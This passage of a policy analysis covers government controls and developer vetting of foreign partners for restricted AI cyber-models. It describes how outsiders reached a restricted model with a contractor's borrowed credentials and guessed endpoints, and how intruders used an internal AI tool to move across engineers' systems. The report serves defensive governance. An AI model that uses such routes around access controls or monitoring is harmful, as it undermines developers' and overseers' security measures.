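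The department's earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the department's website at the end of June.

The government's best argument is that the model's answers can release controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 explains how to build an exploit, its reply releases that information to the user. The rules from the Wassenaar Arrangement already control technology required to develop intrusion software, so the government can make this argument without a new category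 for AI models.

But it would justify only a narrower rule than the one Lutnick imposed. A translated patient leaflet, for example, is not attack technology, and the exemption for vulnerability disclosure would probably cover much of what the viewer company needs to repair its own product. To bar foreigners from Fable 5 altogether, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the controlled answers from them, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard essay adds that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

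The argument is much stronger for Mythos 5, because Anthropic gives it to some partners so that they can develop exploits. A developer that offers that kind of access abroad would be unwise to rely on the old cloud opinions alone.

Commerce could also argue that access is almost as good as a copy, because a foreign user might collect enough answers to train a rival model. The danger is real, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for an AI model.

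### Why the question is still open

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, asking the court to cancel the directive and arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided whether access to a hosted model is an export.

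Congress may settle the matter instead. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of technology covered by the export rules. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Its supporters evidently thought the department lacked this power, which supports the case against the directive.

The government has other options even if a court rejects the June theory. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could define the abilities that worry it and put models that have them in a temporary category on its control list. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The legal doubt gives a developer reason to negotiate hard and perhaps to sue, but not to expect that access will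 continue in the meantime.

### The voluntary process

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order with a gentler procedure. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests, which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

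A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even 30 days of government testing would have cut Mythos Preview's head start from about five months to four, assuming rivals still caught up on the same date.

The order does not mention foreign partners. Its examples of organizations that should get better tools are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An official who followed it closely would have little reason to suggest a Polish electricity company.

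The order also protects developers less than it might seem. Its text provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement, though a White House official later told Axios that the order bars compulsory licensing. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Lutnick used such powers on 12 June.

### Who chose GPT-5.6's first customers?

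Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials merely saw the names. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government approved the partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have understood it that way. According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of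 GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, he wrote on X that he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When reporters described this as approval from the administration, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

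The official was probably right about the law, since OpenAI had agreed to a request, but few companies in OpenAI's position would feel free to refuse one. OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department force a rival's best models offline, and an administration official had told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. Outsiders can see only parts of what followed, because the security agency's tests are classified and the order does not require anyone to publish which models it covers or which partners officials helped choose. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses quickly.

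As far as Anthropic's rules show, it reviews applications jointly with the government only for Specialized Access, the top tier. A foreign firm that can do its work with Red Team Access may therefore prefer that tier, but an is-informed letter could apply to it just as easily.

### When to tell the government

Earlier notice might not have prevented the June ban. SK Telecom had already lost its access when Amazon raised its concerns, and a person close to Anthropic told Wired that the company saw the two matters as separate. But if the officials' account is right, the delay over 50 names gave them a grievance that Anthropic could easily have avoided.

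A developer should send the government each foreign partner's name before it opens the partner's account. Ten working days' notice seems reasonable. That would take up about a tenth of a five-month head start, or less if the developer carries out its security checks at the same time. A partner that is under attack cannot wait that long, but the developer could scan the partner's software itself in the meantime.

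The notice should make clear that the developer has made its own decision and is informing the government of it. Otherwise an official can block a partner indefinitely by not replying. Approval also doesn't guarantee continued access. Any foreign organizations among the approved 111 lost access to the new models on 12 June, along with everyone else.

Officials need to know who the partner is, who owns it, what level of access it will have and why the developer chose it. They do not need its source code or a list of its weaknesses. The developer should tell organizations before they apply that it will give officials the information they need. Some foreign utilities will then decide not to apply, which is better for both sides than withdrawing later.

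The developer should also notify the government when a partner changes owners or moves to a higher tier, and when someone finds a serious way around a model's safeguards. Notice of a safeguard bypass is more useful if it includes a comparison with other models. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic could already point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same ability, but it did not publish its results for the full set of models until 30 June. Officials were reportedly unmoved by Amodei's arguments that day, so better evidence might not have prevented the ban, but it might have shortened it.

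### What to write down

The four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions. They wanted to know what evidence the department had, who had evaluated it, when officials first told Anthropic of their concerns, and what would persuade them to restore access. A developer that overrules an applicant, or defends one, should be able to answer much the same questions about its own decision. For each foreign partner it should record:

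- the partner's legal name, ultimate owner and government clients, with the date of the last check,
- the model and level of access, and the work that the developer approved,
- each concern that anyone raised, and why the developer accepted or rejected it,
- who made the decision, when the developer told the government, and any reply, and
- what evidence would lead the developer to suspend the partner.

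For SK Telecom, this record could have fit on one page and would have included the company's small business in China before any official asked about it.

The developer should record the government's requests just as carefully, including the official's name, the legal power invoked and the reason given. Press reports are already unclear about whether the government made a request or gave an order. Wired wrote that the White House "asked" Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, while The Decoder's summary, *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, says the White House told it to. The difference matters because a request leaves the decision with the developer, which then has to justify it to the partner.

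When officials object to a partner without giving a reason, the safest response is usually to suspend the partner's access first and ask for the reason afterwards. A suspension is easy to reverse, whereas openly defying the officials could put every other partner's access at risk. But the developer should set a date for reviewing the suspension, so that an unexplained objection doesn't exclude the partner permanently.

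### How to remove one partner and keep the rest

Anthropic could cut off SK Telecom without affecting anyone else. It could not cut off only foreign nationals, because it had never sorted its users by nationality. Fable 5 served hundreds of millions of people, and sorting them within 90 minutes was impossible.

After an order like the June directive, a small programme could keep the model running for everyone who isn't a foreign person under American law, if the developer had already recorded each user's status. If 200 organizations each had 75 users, the limit for Red Team Access, the developer would have to check 15,000 people. But every partner would have to sort its staff by citizenship, and Anthropic decided against restricting access by nationality partly to protect users' privacy.

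A simpler method is to record only each organization's country and give each organization a separate account. This would not satisfy a ban on foreign individuals, but it would be enough for an order like Lutnick's second letter, which exempted whole institutions, including their foreign staff. A developer with such a list ready could ask for that exemption on the first day of a ban. Anthropic's partners waited two weeks for it. Under either method, partners abroad would still lose the model.

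The off switch also has to work wherever customers reach the model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later, which suggests that access through those clouds takes longer to change. Foreign clients can also reach a model through security firms that run it for them. The developer should test the switch on all of these routes before it is needed.

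A partner that loses the newest model may still have access to others. The June directive covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. If an order cut off the viewer company's access, its programmers could keep working from the flaw reports they already had, and an older model could help them write the fixes.

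## Which limits still work after a partner is admitted?

A developer vets an organization, but the model's users are that organization's employees and contractors, working on its computers. Even if an applicant's owners and the laws it is subject to pose no risk, an employee or contractor may be dishonest, or an intruder may control one of its computers. In four recent cases, the problem came from a person or machine that an organization already trusted.

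### A contractor's login to Mythos

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this about two weeks later, citing documents and an unnamed source. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

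A Discord-linked group accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The group located the model partly with data from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, and partly by making an educated guess based on the web addresses of Anthropic's other models (Hackread, *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*, 2026).

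The group seems to have acted more out of curiosity than criminal intent. Tom's Hardware reported that the members had asked Mythos only for simple things. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck thought Anthropic's publicity had been "effectively a challenge" to get in. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that there were three intruders and that Anthropic had revoked their access by 28 April.

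The contractor was Anthropic's own supplier, so vetting Glasswing's partners, however thorough, would not have prevented the access. Approving accounts for Mythos one by one might have helped, because a login meant for other models would not have opened it. Requiring a physical key would also have made the login much harder to share. An alarm for hacking requests would probably not have gone off, because the group reportedly made none. In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorized access, which suggests it may have learned of the problem from journalists.

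### Insiders with good references

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that finds vulnerabilities and builds exploits. His employer meant to sell its tools only to the US government and selected allies. Over three years starting in 2022, Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million. Williams reportedly made $1.3 million.

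Almost any vetting procedure would have approved him. He was an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, according to Lawfare, and his employer was a trusted American supplier. The US Treasury did not sanction the broker until the day of the sentencing, according to CyberScoop, years after the first theft.

It might have mattered if the company had required a second person, from outside Williams's chain of command, to give approval before anyone could copy exploit code out of its systems. A developer could ask the same of partners that use its model to write exploits. Whoever reviews the partner's use should not report to the people who use the model most.

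The second insider case involves employees of firms that help victims of ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the owner pays. In 2025 US prosecutors charged an incident-response manager at Sygnia and a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint with taking part in ransomware attacks. Both later pleaded guilty. Firms like theirs are natural applicants for a trusted access programme, and their staff need to know how attacks work.

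A developer could require such a firm to link each piece of work to a client. A responder who asked the model about another company's network would then have to explain why. This would keep the most capable model out of some of these schemes, but it would not catch someone who attacked a client or who did the criminal work at home with GLM-5.3.

### The AI tool inside Binance

The thieves who took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 had spent five months getting there. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the company's account:

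- In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues.
- In September someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted a second engineer on a recruitment platform. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
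- On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two more developers.
- Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorizes payments, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance hack, but North Korea denied it. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought Binance's AI tool was the only new element in the attack. He said the other elements included reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post).

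Nobody has suggested that the tool was a specialized hacking model. An intruder who reaches an AI tool can use whatever permissions its owner has given it, and if the tool works across many colleagues' systems, the intruder can easily move between them. Binance could have required separate human approval before the tool acted on another engineer's systems. An alert on 20 October would have left nine days to stop the theft.

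This problem is worse for a partner with early access to Mythos 5.2. If the partner connects the model to its source code, test machines and list of unfixed flaws, an intruder on one engineer's laptop might reach all of them. A developer should therefore ask what the partner will connect to the model, as well as who will use it.

Segal also noticed that engineers have a reason not to report a job interview they suspect was fake, since doing so means admitting they were job-hunting. Segal suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish people who report such a mistake. Developers face the same problem with partners. If every partner that reports an intrusion permanently loses its place, the next one will be slower to report.

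### Four levels of access

A developer can reduce the damage all these people could do by giving a partner less to misuse. The four access tiers below describe only what a partner can do. They don't exactly match the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, which also depend on who is applying.

| Tier | What the partner receives | What the tier prevents | What a thief could still take |
|---|---|---|---|
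| Findings only | Reports on flaws in its software | Any use of the model | The reports |
| Fixed scan | A scanning tool for code it controls | Other targets, free instructions | The scan results |
| Supervised use | The hosted model, for named users under logging | Anonymous use and some requests | Whatever the model tells a user |
| Broad use | The hosted model with few refusals | Very little | Flaws and working exploits for many products |

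Under a findings-only arrangement, the developer's staff scan the code and send the partner only what they find. The partner has no account for an intruder to hijack and no stream of answers that could be used to train a rival model. The partner can still leak the reports, or a government can demand them.

The developer can limit that damage by sending the reports in batches. If a scan of the hospital viewer finds 60 flaws and the company can fix ten a week, sending ten at a time doesn't slow repairs, and a single leak would expose at most ten unfixed flaws. The developer should send the most dangerous flaws first. It can also leave out proof-of-concept code, as Microsoft does for some members of MAPP, though a repair team may then need longer to understand a flaw.

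This tier requires the most work from the developer per partner. Companies with private code must also hand it over, which some foreign companies will refuse to do.

In a **fixed scan**, the partner starts the scan but can't change the instructions, which the developer wrote. Claude Security works this way when it uses Mythos 5. An intruder could learn a lot about the partner's product but could not use the model against another target, such as a bank.

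It is hard to prove that the partner controls the code. A company can show that it owns a repository, the place where its programmers store their work, but most products contain software that other people wrote. A scan of the hospital viewer would also cover the volunteers' X-ray code, and would probably find the unchecked number. The developer should allow that part of the scan, because the flaw endangers the company's own customers. It should require the partner to report such flaws to the maintainers promptly, and should report them itself if the partner does not.

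Under supervised use, named employees can ask the model questions, follow up on a suspicious result and test whether a repair works. A fixed tool is poorly suited to this because an engineer who doubts a finding needs to ask why the model reached it. The developer keeps some refusals in place and records each request and who made it.

Most of the protection at this tier comes from the chance of getting caught. Logging deters an employee who is worried about their career, but it does little against a foreign intelligence service that is using the employee's account. The developer may also not read the log until after the harm is done.

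In the **broad use** tier, the model will write exploits and help attack live systems, because the partner's job is to test other organizations' defences. A developer can't remove those abilities without making the tier useless. The main remaining limits are the contract and the partner's own discipline, and Williams's employer had presumably relied on both.

The viewer company could repair most of its product using a fixed scan. Two or three of its engineers might need supervised use for a few weeks to investigate the hardest flaws. The company's work doesn't require broad use. With access limited this way, the most damaging thing its owner in Abu Dhabi could usually obtain is a list of flaws in the viewer and the code inside it.

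### Keys, accounts and projects

Supervised and broad use depend on knowing who is using the model. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. It does not accept passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager, because it wants a credential that nobody can copy to another device. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organizations go through a separate process, so a developer that wants every employee of a partner to use a key has to require it in the partner's terms.

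OpenAI also makes a user who has lost every key wait 48 hours to regain access with a saved recovery code, and support staff cannot shorten the wait. That delay is a problem for a defender in the middle of an attack, so a partner should register a spare key for each person.

A key would have hindered the forum members who borrowed a contractor's credentials, but not Williams, who could have used his own key. It also gives limited protection when an intruder controls the computer where an honest employee has signed in, as happened at Binance.

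Requiring permission for each project limits what a stolen account can reach. At OpenAI, an owner of the customer's organization must switch on Daybreak for a project, which a project owner cannot do alone. The default project is not eligible. Programs that send requests to GPT-6 Sol must also specify the Daybreak setting, or they get the model with its standard safeguards. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that requests come from an approved internet address.

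These controls work well against carelessness. If a programmer at the viewer company accidentally publishes a credential from the marketing department's project, whoever finds it gets only the ordinary model. The controls are weaker against a dishonest partner, whose managers control the settings, and against an intruder inside the partner's network, whose requests may come from the approved address.

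Spending limits help in a cruder way. A partner testing one product needs to use the model far less than someone searching a thousand products or collecting answers to train a rival model. The developer can set the limit a little above the expected need and ask for a reason before raising it.

### What to keep, and for how long

Logs help only if someone keeps them, and partners have good reasons to want them deleted. The requests contain private source code, and the answers contain unfixed flaws. A developer that kept all the logs for 200 partners would hold a very valuable collection of zero-days, which hackers could steal and its own government could obtain with a warrant.

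OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. A customer that wants Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the customer's content in the usual way, asks for it during its application or before using the model. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with this setting also need what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, presumably so that some safety checks can continue.

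A common compromise would be to delete log entries after 30 days. In the Mythos case, the intruders had been active for about two weeks when Bloomberg reported on them, so a 30-day log would have covered all their activity. When Binance published its findings on 3 November, a 30-day log would have gone back to early October and included the misuse of the AI tool, but not the infection in June or the approach in September. In the Williams case, the log would have covered one month out of three years.

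The developer would do better to keep different records for different lengths of time. It could keep a short record of who used the model, when, and on which project for several years, since this reveals little about anyone's code. It could delete the full text of ordinary requests after 30 days. It should keep the details of each flaw until a fix is released, because it will need them if the partner turns out to be untrustworthy. If the partner does not want the developer to have those details, an independent firm could hold them.

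Some partners will refuse even this, and the law will require a few to refuse. The developer can still offer them a fixed scan or share findings with them. If it gave them broad use with no record, it would be unable to investigate anything, and probably no foreign partner is important enough to justify that.

### Comparing use with the stated purpose

A developer can check a partner's requests against the approved purpose only if that purpose is precise. Almost any request fits "security research", but a reviewer can check whether a request fits "testing versions 4 and 5 of our hospital viewer".

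Even a good automatic check will mostly flag innocent people, because few users are dishonest. If five of a programme's 15,000 users misuse the model, a check that catches four of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest users will produce about 154 alarms, 150 of them false. If a precise statement of purpose cut the false alarms to 0.1% of honest users, there would be about 19 alarms, roughly one in five of them real. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones the developer should still begin by asking the partner's security manager about an alarm. Immediate suspension makes sense when the requests themselves point to an attack in progress.

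Security-testing firms are harder to review because their targets change every week. The developer can ask them to register each job beforehand, listing the client, the dates and the systems the client has agreed to let them test. It can then contact a few clients at random to confirm. Some clients want nobody to know they are being tested, so the developer may have to accept a sealed record that it opens only after an alarm.

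OpenAI warns customers that even after approval, it may block, slow or reroute requests that look high-risk or too ambiguous. This will sometimes stop legitimate work, so a partner in another time zone needs a contact it can reach during its own working hours.

### Subcontractors

The simplest rule for subcontractors is that nobody gets access through somebody else. If the viewer company hires a testing firm in Bucharest, the developer approves that firm by name, its testers get their own accounts, and those accounts close when the job ends. When someone with an account leaves, the partner should also tell the developer within a day. OpenAI already forbids customers from sharing access without its consent.

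The developer has to follow the same rule. The April intruders came in through an Anthropic contractor, and SiliconANGLE quotes Ram Varadarajan of the security firm Acalvio as saying that the controlled release "failed at its weakest link". IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) afterwards advised companies to scrutinize their AI vendors more closely. A foreign company about to upload its source code could reasonably ask an American developer which contractors will be able to see it.

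No list of approved subcontractors will cover every company whose leaked data could help an outsider reach a model. The forum members used data from Mercor's breach, and vetting the evaluation company's staff would not have stopped that data from circulating. This is a reason to make sure that knowing a model's location never helps anyone use it.

### Access that ends by itself

Access should expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise accounts stay open after the project ends, and sometimes after the employee leaves. Six months is a sensible term for supervised use. For broad use, three months may be better, since the partner could do more harm.

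At renewal, the partner should confirm who owns it, who its users are, which subcontractors it employs and whether its legal duties have changed. It should also report which flaws it has fixed. A partner that has found 80 flaws and fixed three needs help with repairs more than it needs further use of the model, though it shouldn't necessarily be expelled.

A developer could repeat its checks when customers move to a new model, which would avoid interrupting anyone's work. For example, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface on 1 February 2027, so the remaining customers have to move to another model by then.

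Renewal would catch a change of owner or a forgotten account, but probably not someone like Williams. With six-month terms, his employer would have come up for renewal about six times while he was stealing from it, and each time the company's ownership, customers and reputation would have looked excellent.

### What revocation leaves behind

A developer can switch off access quickly. OpenAI says changes to a project's Daybreak setting take effect within about 15 minutes. But an individual who loses approval keeps their ordinary account and all existing chats. Deleting the chats would achieve little, because the person could have copied them and would still know about any flaws they had learned of.

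Binance ran into this problem in June. It replaced the first targeted engineer's computer and reset his credentials, which was the right response, but the attackers used what they had learned about his colleagues to choose their next target. After the theft, Binance went further by rebuilding systems and retiring the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

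A developer that revokes access because it suspects a leak should assume that attackers know every unfixed flaw the partner found. Suppose the viewer company loses its access after an intrusion, and the developer's records show that the model found 40 flaws for it, 25 of which have fixes. The developer can warn the maintainers of the software with the other 15 the same day, help them write patches and agree on an earlier publication date. Without those records, it would have to search the code again or rely on a list from the company whose security had just failed.

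Cutting off an honest partner that has been hacked can also help the attackers, because the partner loses its best defensive tool when it most needs one. The developer should close the partner's accounts but keep scanning the partner's software and send the results to a contact the developer has confirmed by telephone. The partner can apply to return to its old tier once it has removed the attackers and replaced its keys.

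## What is lost when defenders abroad are left out?

Most of the world's organizations have never had an account and usually get nothing from the developer, whereas a partner that loses its account can still receive scan results. How much these organizations lose depends mainly on who can fix the software they run.

### Damage that crosses borders

Leaving out defenders abroad can hurt people in the United States. If an American developer turns away the maker of the hospital viewers because its owner is in Abu Dhabi, flaws will also remain in the viewers that the maker has sold to hospitals in Ohio.

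Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) illustrates the point with two worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In May 2017 WannaCry, the attack that disrupted English hospitals, hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. NotPetya followed weeks later and did even more damage, spreading at first through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing taxes. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, and Merck, an American drug maker, had operations in Ukraine and each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. M.E.Doc's maker would have failed a test like Glasswing's, because Ukraine has far fewer than 100 million people.

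These worms show how far the damage can spread, but early access to an AI model might not have helped against either one. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but the victims had not installed the fix. The attackers behind NotPetya took over the server that sent out M.E.Doc's updates, so a scan of the program's own code might have found nothing.

WannaCry also shows how hard it is to predict which defenders will matter. A 22-year-old researcher in Devon, who would not have been on anyone's list of critical organizations, found its kill switch.

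The people who maintain shared code also live in many countries. Stenberg, who maintains curl, lives in Sweden. Glasswing reaches some of them indirectly, since Anthropic included non-profit open-source security organizations and gave $4 million in donations, according to Just Security. Anthropic also reports flaws to maintainers wherever they live. The 629 patches for 5,087 reports suggest that many maintainers lack time more than they lack findings. A maintainer with direct access could at least use the model to check a doubtful report or draft a fix.

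Operators abroad complain that they face the same attackers as everyone else. A criminal can use GLM-5.3 against a bank in Nairobi as easily as against one in New York, whether or not the Nairobi bank has a comparable tool.

### Fixes that travel without the model

The case for a short list starts with the fact that most people never repair their own software. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, a school in Lagos could install the same update as a school in Boston, without needing its own account.

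Each extra account also adds some risk. At the leak rates suggested by Microsoft's MAPP programme, adding 100 partners would bring a 7% to 20% chance of at least one leak in a year, or 3% to 9% during a five-month head start. Those rates are rough, but they are high enough that a developer should want a specific benefit from each partner. Including users of ordinary commercial software often brings no such benefit.

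The argument fails where no early partner can write the fix.

| Software | Who can fix it | Does a short list of global suppliers protect foreign users? |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and operating systems | The global supplier | Yes, once they install the update |
| Shared open-source code | Its maintainers, then every company that builds on it | Partly, if those companies act |
| A bank's own payment system | The bank or a local contractor | No |
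| A state's tax or prescription system | The government or its contractor | No |
| Controls in a power station or factory | The manufacturer for the device, local engineers for the program that runs the plant | Partly |

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that even in the United States, Glasswing doesn't cover code written for the government's own use, which only the government is in a position to secure. Similarly, Glasswing doesn't cover the code of the firm that runs Slovenia's electronic prescriptions, and only that firm is in a position to fix its mistakes, since improvements to Windows or Firefox won't repair them.

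Industrial systems are also hard to update, because hospitals and utilities have to keep running all day and an operator may be unable to stop a turbine. Some weaknesses aren't in the supplier's code. The criminals whose attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote login that required only a password. Someone who knows the local network has to find that kind of mistake.

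Obscurity used to give local systems some protection, since few criminals would spend months studying Slovenian prescription software. A cheap model that can analyze the software for them makes such targets more attractive, at least when the attackers can get the code. Excluding defenders abroad may do the most harm to these local systems, though there are no good figures for how much of the world's important software is local.

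### ENISA's five months

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is the best-documented case of a foreign body seeking access. Anthropic and the European Commission met four or five times after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but made little progress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were also pressing for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission, asking for ENISA to be given access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

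Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU then had to set up a secure way to use the model. A source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was to agree on terms. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. A developer needs to see what its partners do with the model, but a public agency has good reason not to want a foreign company looking into its systems.

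ENISA was listed among Glasswing's new members in June, before it could use any model. The export directive of 12 June then barred all foreigners from access, and when it ended, only approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5. South Korea's internet security agency was at a similar stage when the directive came. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) reports that the agency and the Korean companies in Glasswing had received their credentials but had not yet begun using the model.

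On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency may use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute had not received that version either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which safeguards applied to ENISA's copy.

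Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. By early December there was no public sign that ENISA had received either 5.1 or 5.2. Anthropic's October rules moved existing Glasswing members into its top tier, so the agency may have qualified automatically, but neither Anthropic nor ENISA has confirmed this.

By the time ENISA began testing, anyone could download GLM-5.3, so the agency had missed the entire head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders. It did get a stronger model, Mythos 5, three months after the first partners got access.

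The harm to Europe was probably smaller than the debate suggested. Coordinated disclosure sends a flaw to the people who can fix it, so ENISA would not normally have seen the flaws Mythos found, although The Next Web wrote that European agencies could not assess their own systems without seeing them. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that the lack of Mythos was no "doomsday". He said companies were already repairing their products with less sophisticated models, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Some European companies had also joined Glasswing in June.

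ENISA mainly lost time to prepare. An agency that has never used such a model cannot easily tell hospitals what attackers will be able to do with one next year.

The EU's AI Act may speed up the next negotiation. Since 2 August it has allowed the Commission to demand access to AI models, and the Commission had said beforehand that it would do so for Mythos if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this affected Anthropic's decision. But the power is meant for checking a model's risks, and it would not obviously let ENISA use Mythos to scan a member state's tax system.

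### OpenAI's offer and Europe's alternatives

OpenAI moved faster. In May George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the company's talks, wrote to the Commission to offer access to OpenAI's latest cyber model and said the company was also contacting member states. By 10 September ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

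The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* compares ENISA's one-week wait for Astra with its five-month wait for Mythos. The comparison favors OpenAI, which had already released Astra, whereas Mythos has never been generally available. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fairer comparison with Mythos. OpenAI introduced it in August, so ENISA waited several weeks at most. It is still hard to blame the whole difference on the US government, because Anthropic and the Commission had failed to agree for two months before the export directive.

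Europeans are also looking for substitutes. BNP Paribas, a French bank, has expanded its partnership with the Paris developer Mistral to prepare for powerful cyber models, though neither company has shown a model that matches Mythos. Governments have begun replacing American software in neighbouring fields. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the transatlantic relations think tank GMF, notes that domestic intelligence services in France and Germany are dropping the American data company Palantir. GMF still thinks full technological independence is neither achievable nor practical, and Chatham House doubts that the next advance of this size will come from outside the United States or China.

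A European bank that can't get Mythos can already download a Chinese substitute, GLM-5.3, and run it on its own machines without applying for access or letting a foreign company read its logs. This may be a sensible choice for the bank, but it leaves the American developer unable to help a careful defender or to notice if an intruder takes over the bank's copy of the model. A strict policy abroad therefore has a drawback even for a developer that cares only about misuse.

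Both think tanks want governments to work out access together. GMF proposes a transatlantic working group where officials could resolve disputes over export controls. Chatham House suggests that middle powers negotiate as a bloc, because AI companies want their trust and business. A bloc might have shortened ENISA's talks by agreeing on standard terms for logging and secure use, but it could not have stopped the US Commerce Department from acting in June.

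### Are these models uniquely good?

In June a group of security professionals argued that the disputed models were less special than they seemed. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter asking the US government to lift its export controls. The letter had over 40 signatures on the first evening and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

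The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits for them, but said they are "not uniquely good" at it, SC Media reported. They said several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed officials. Anthropic's own tests later supported that narrow point.

Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, but that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn one into a fully autonomous chain of attacks (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). So the letter is better evidence about Fable 5 than about the models that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Mozilla's experience also suggests a real gap in capability, since Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many flaws in Firefox as an earlier Claude model had, though the two efforts may have differed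 in length and method.

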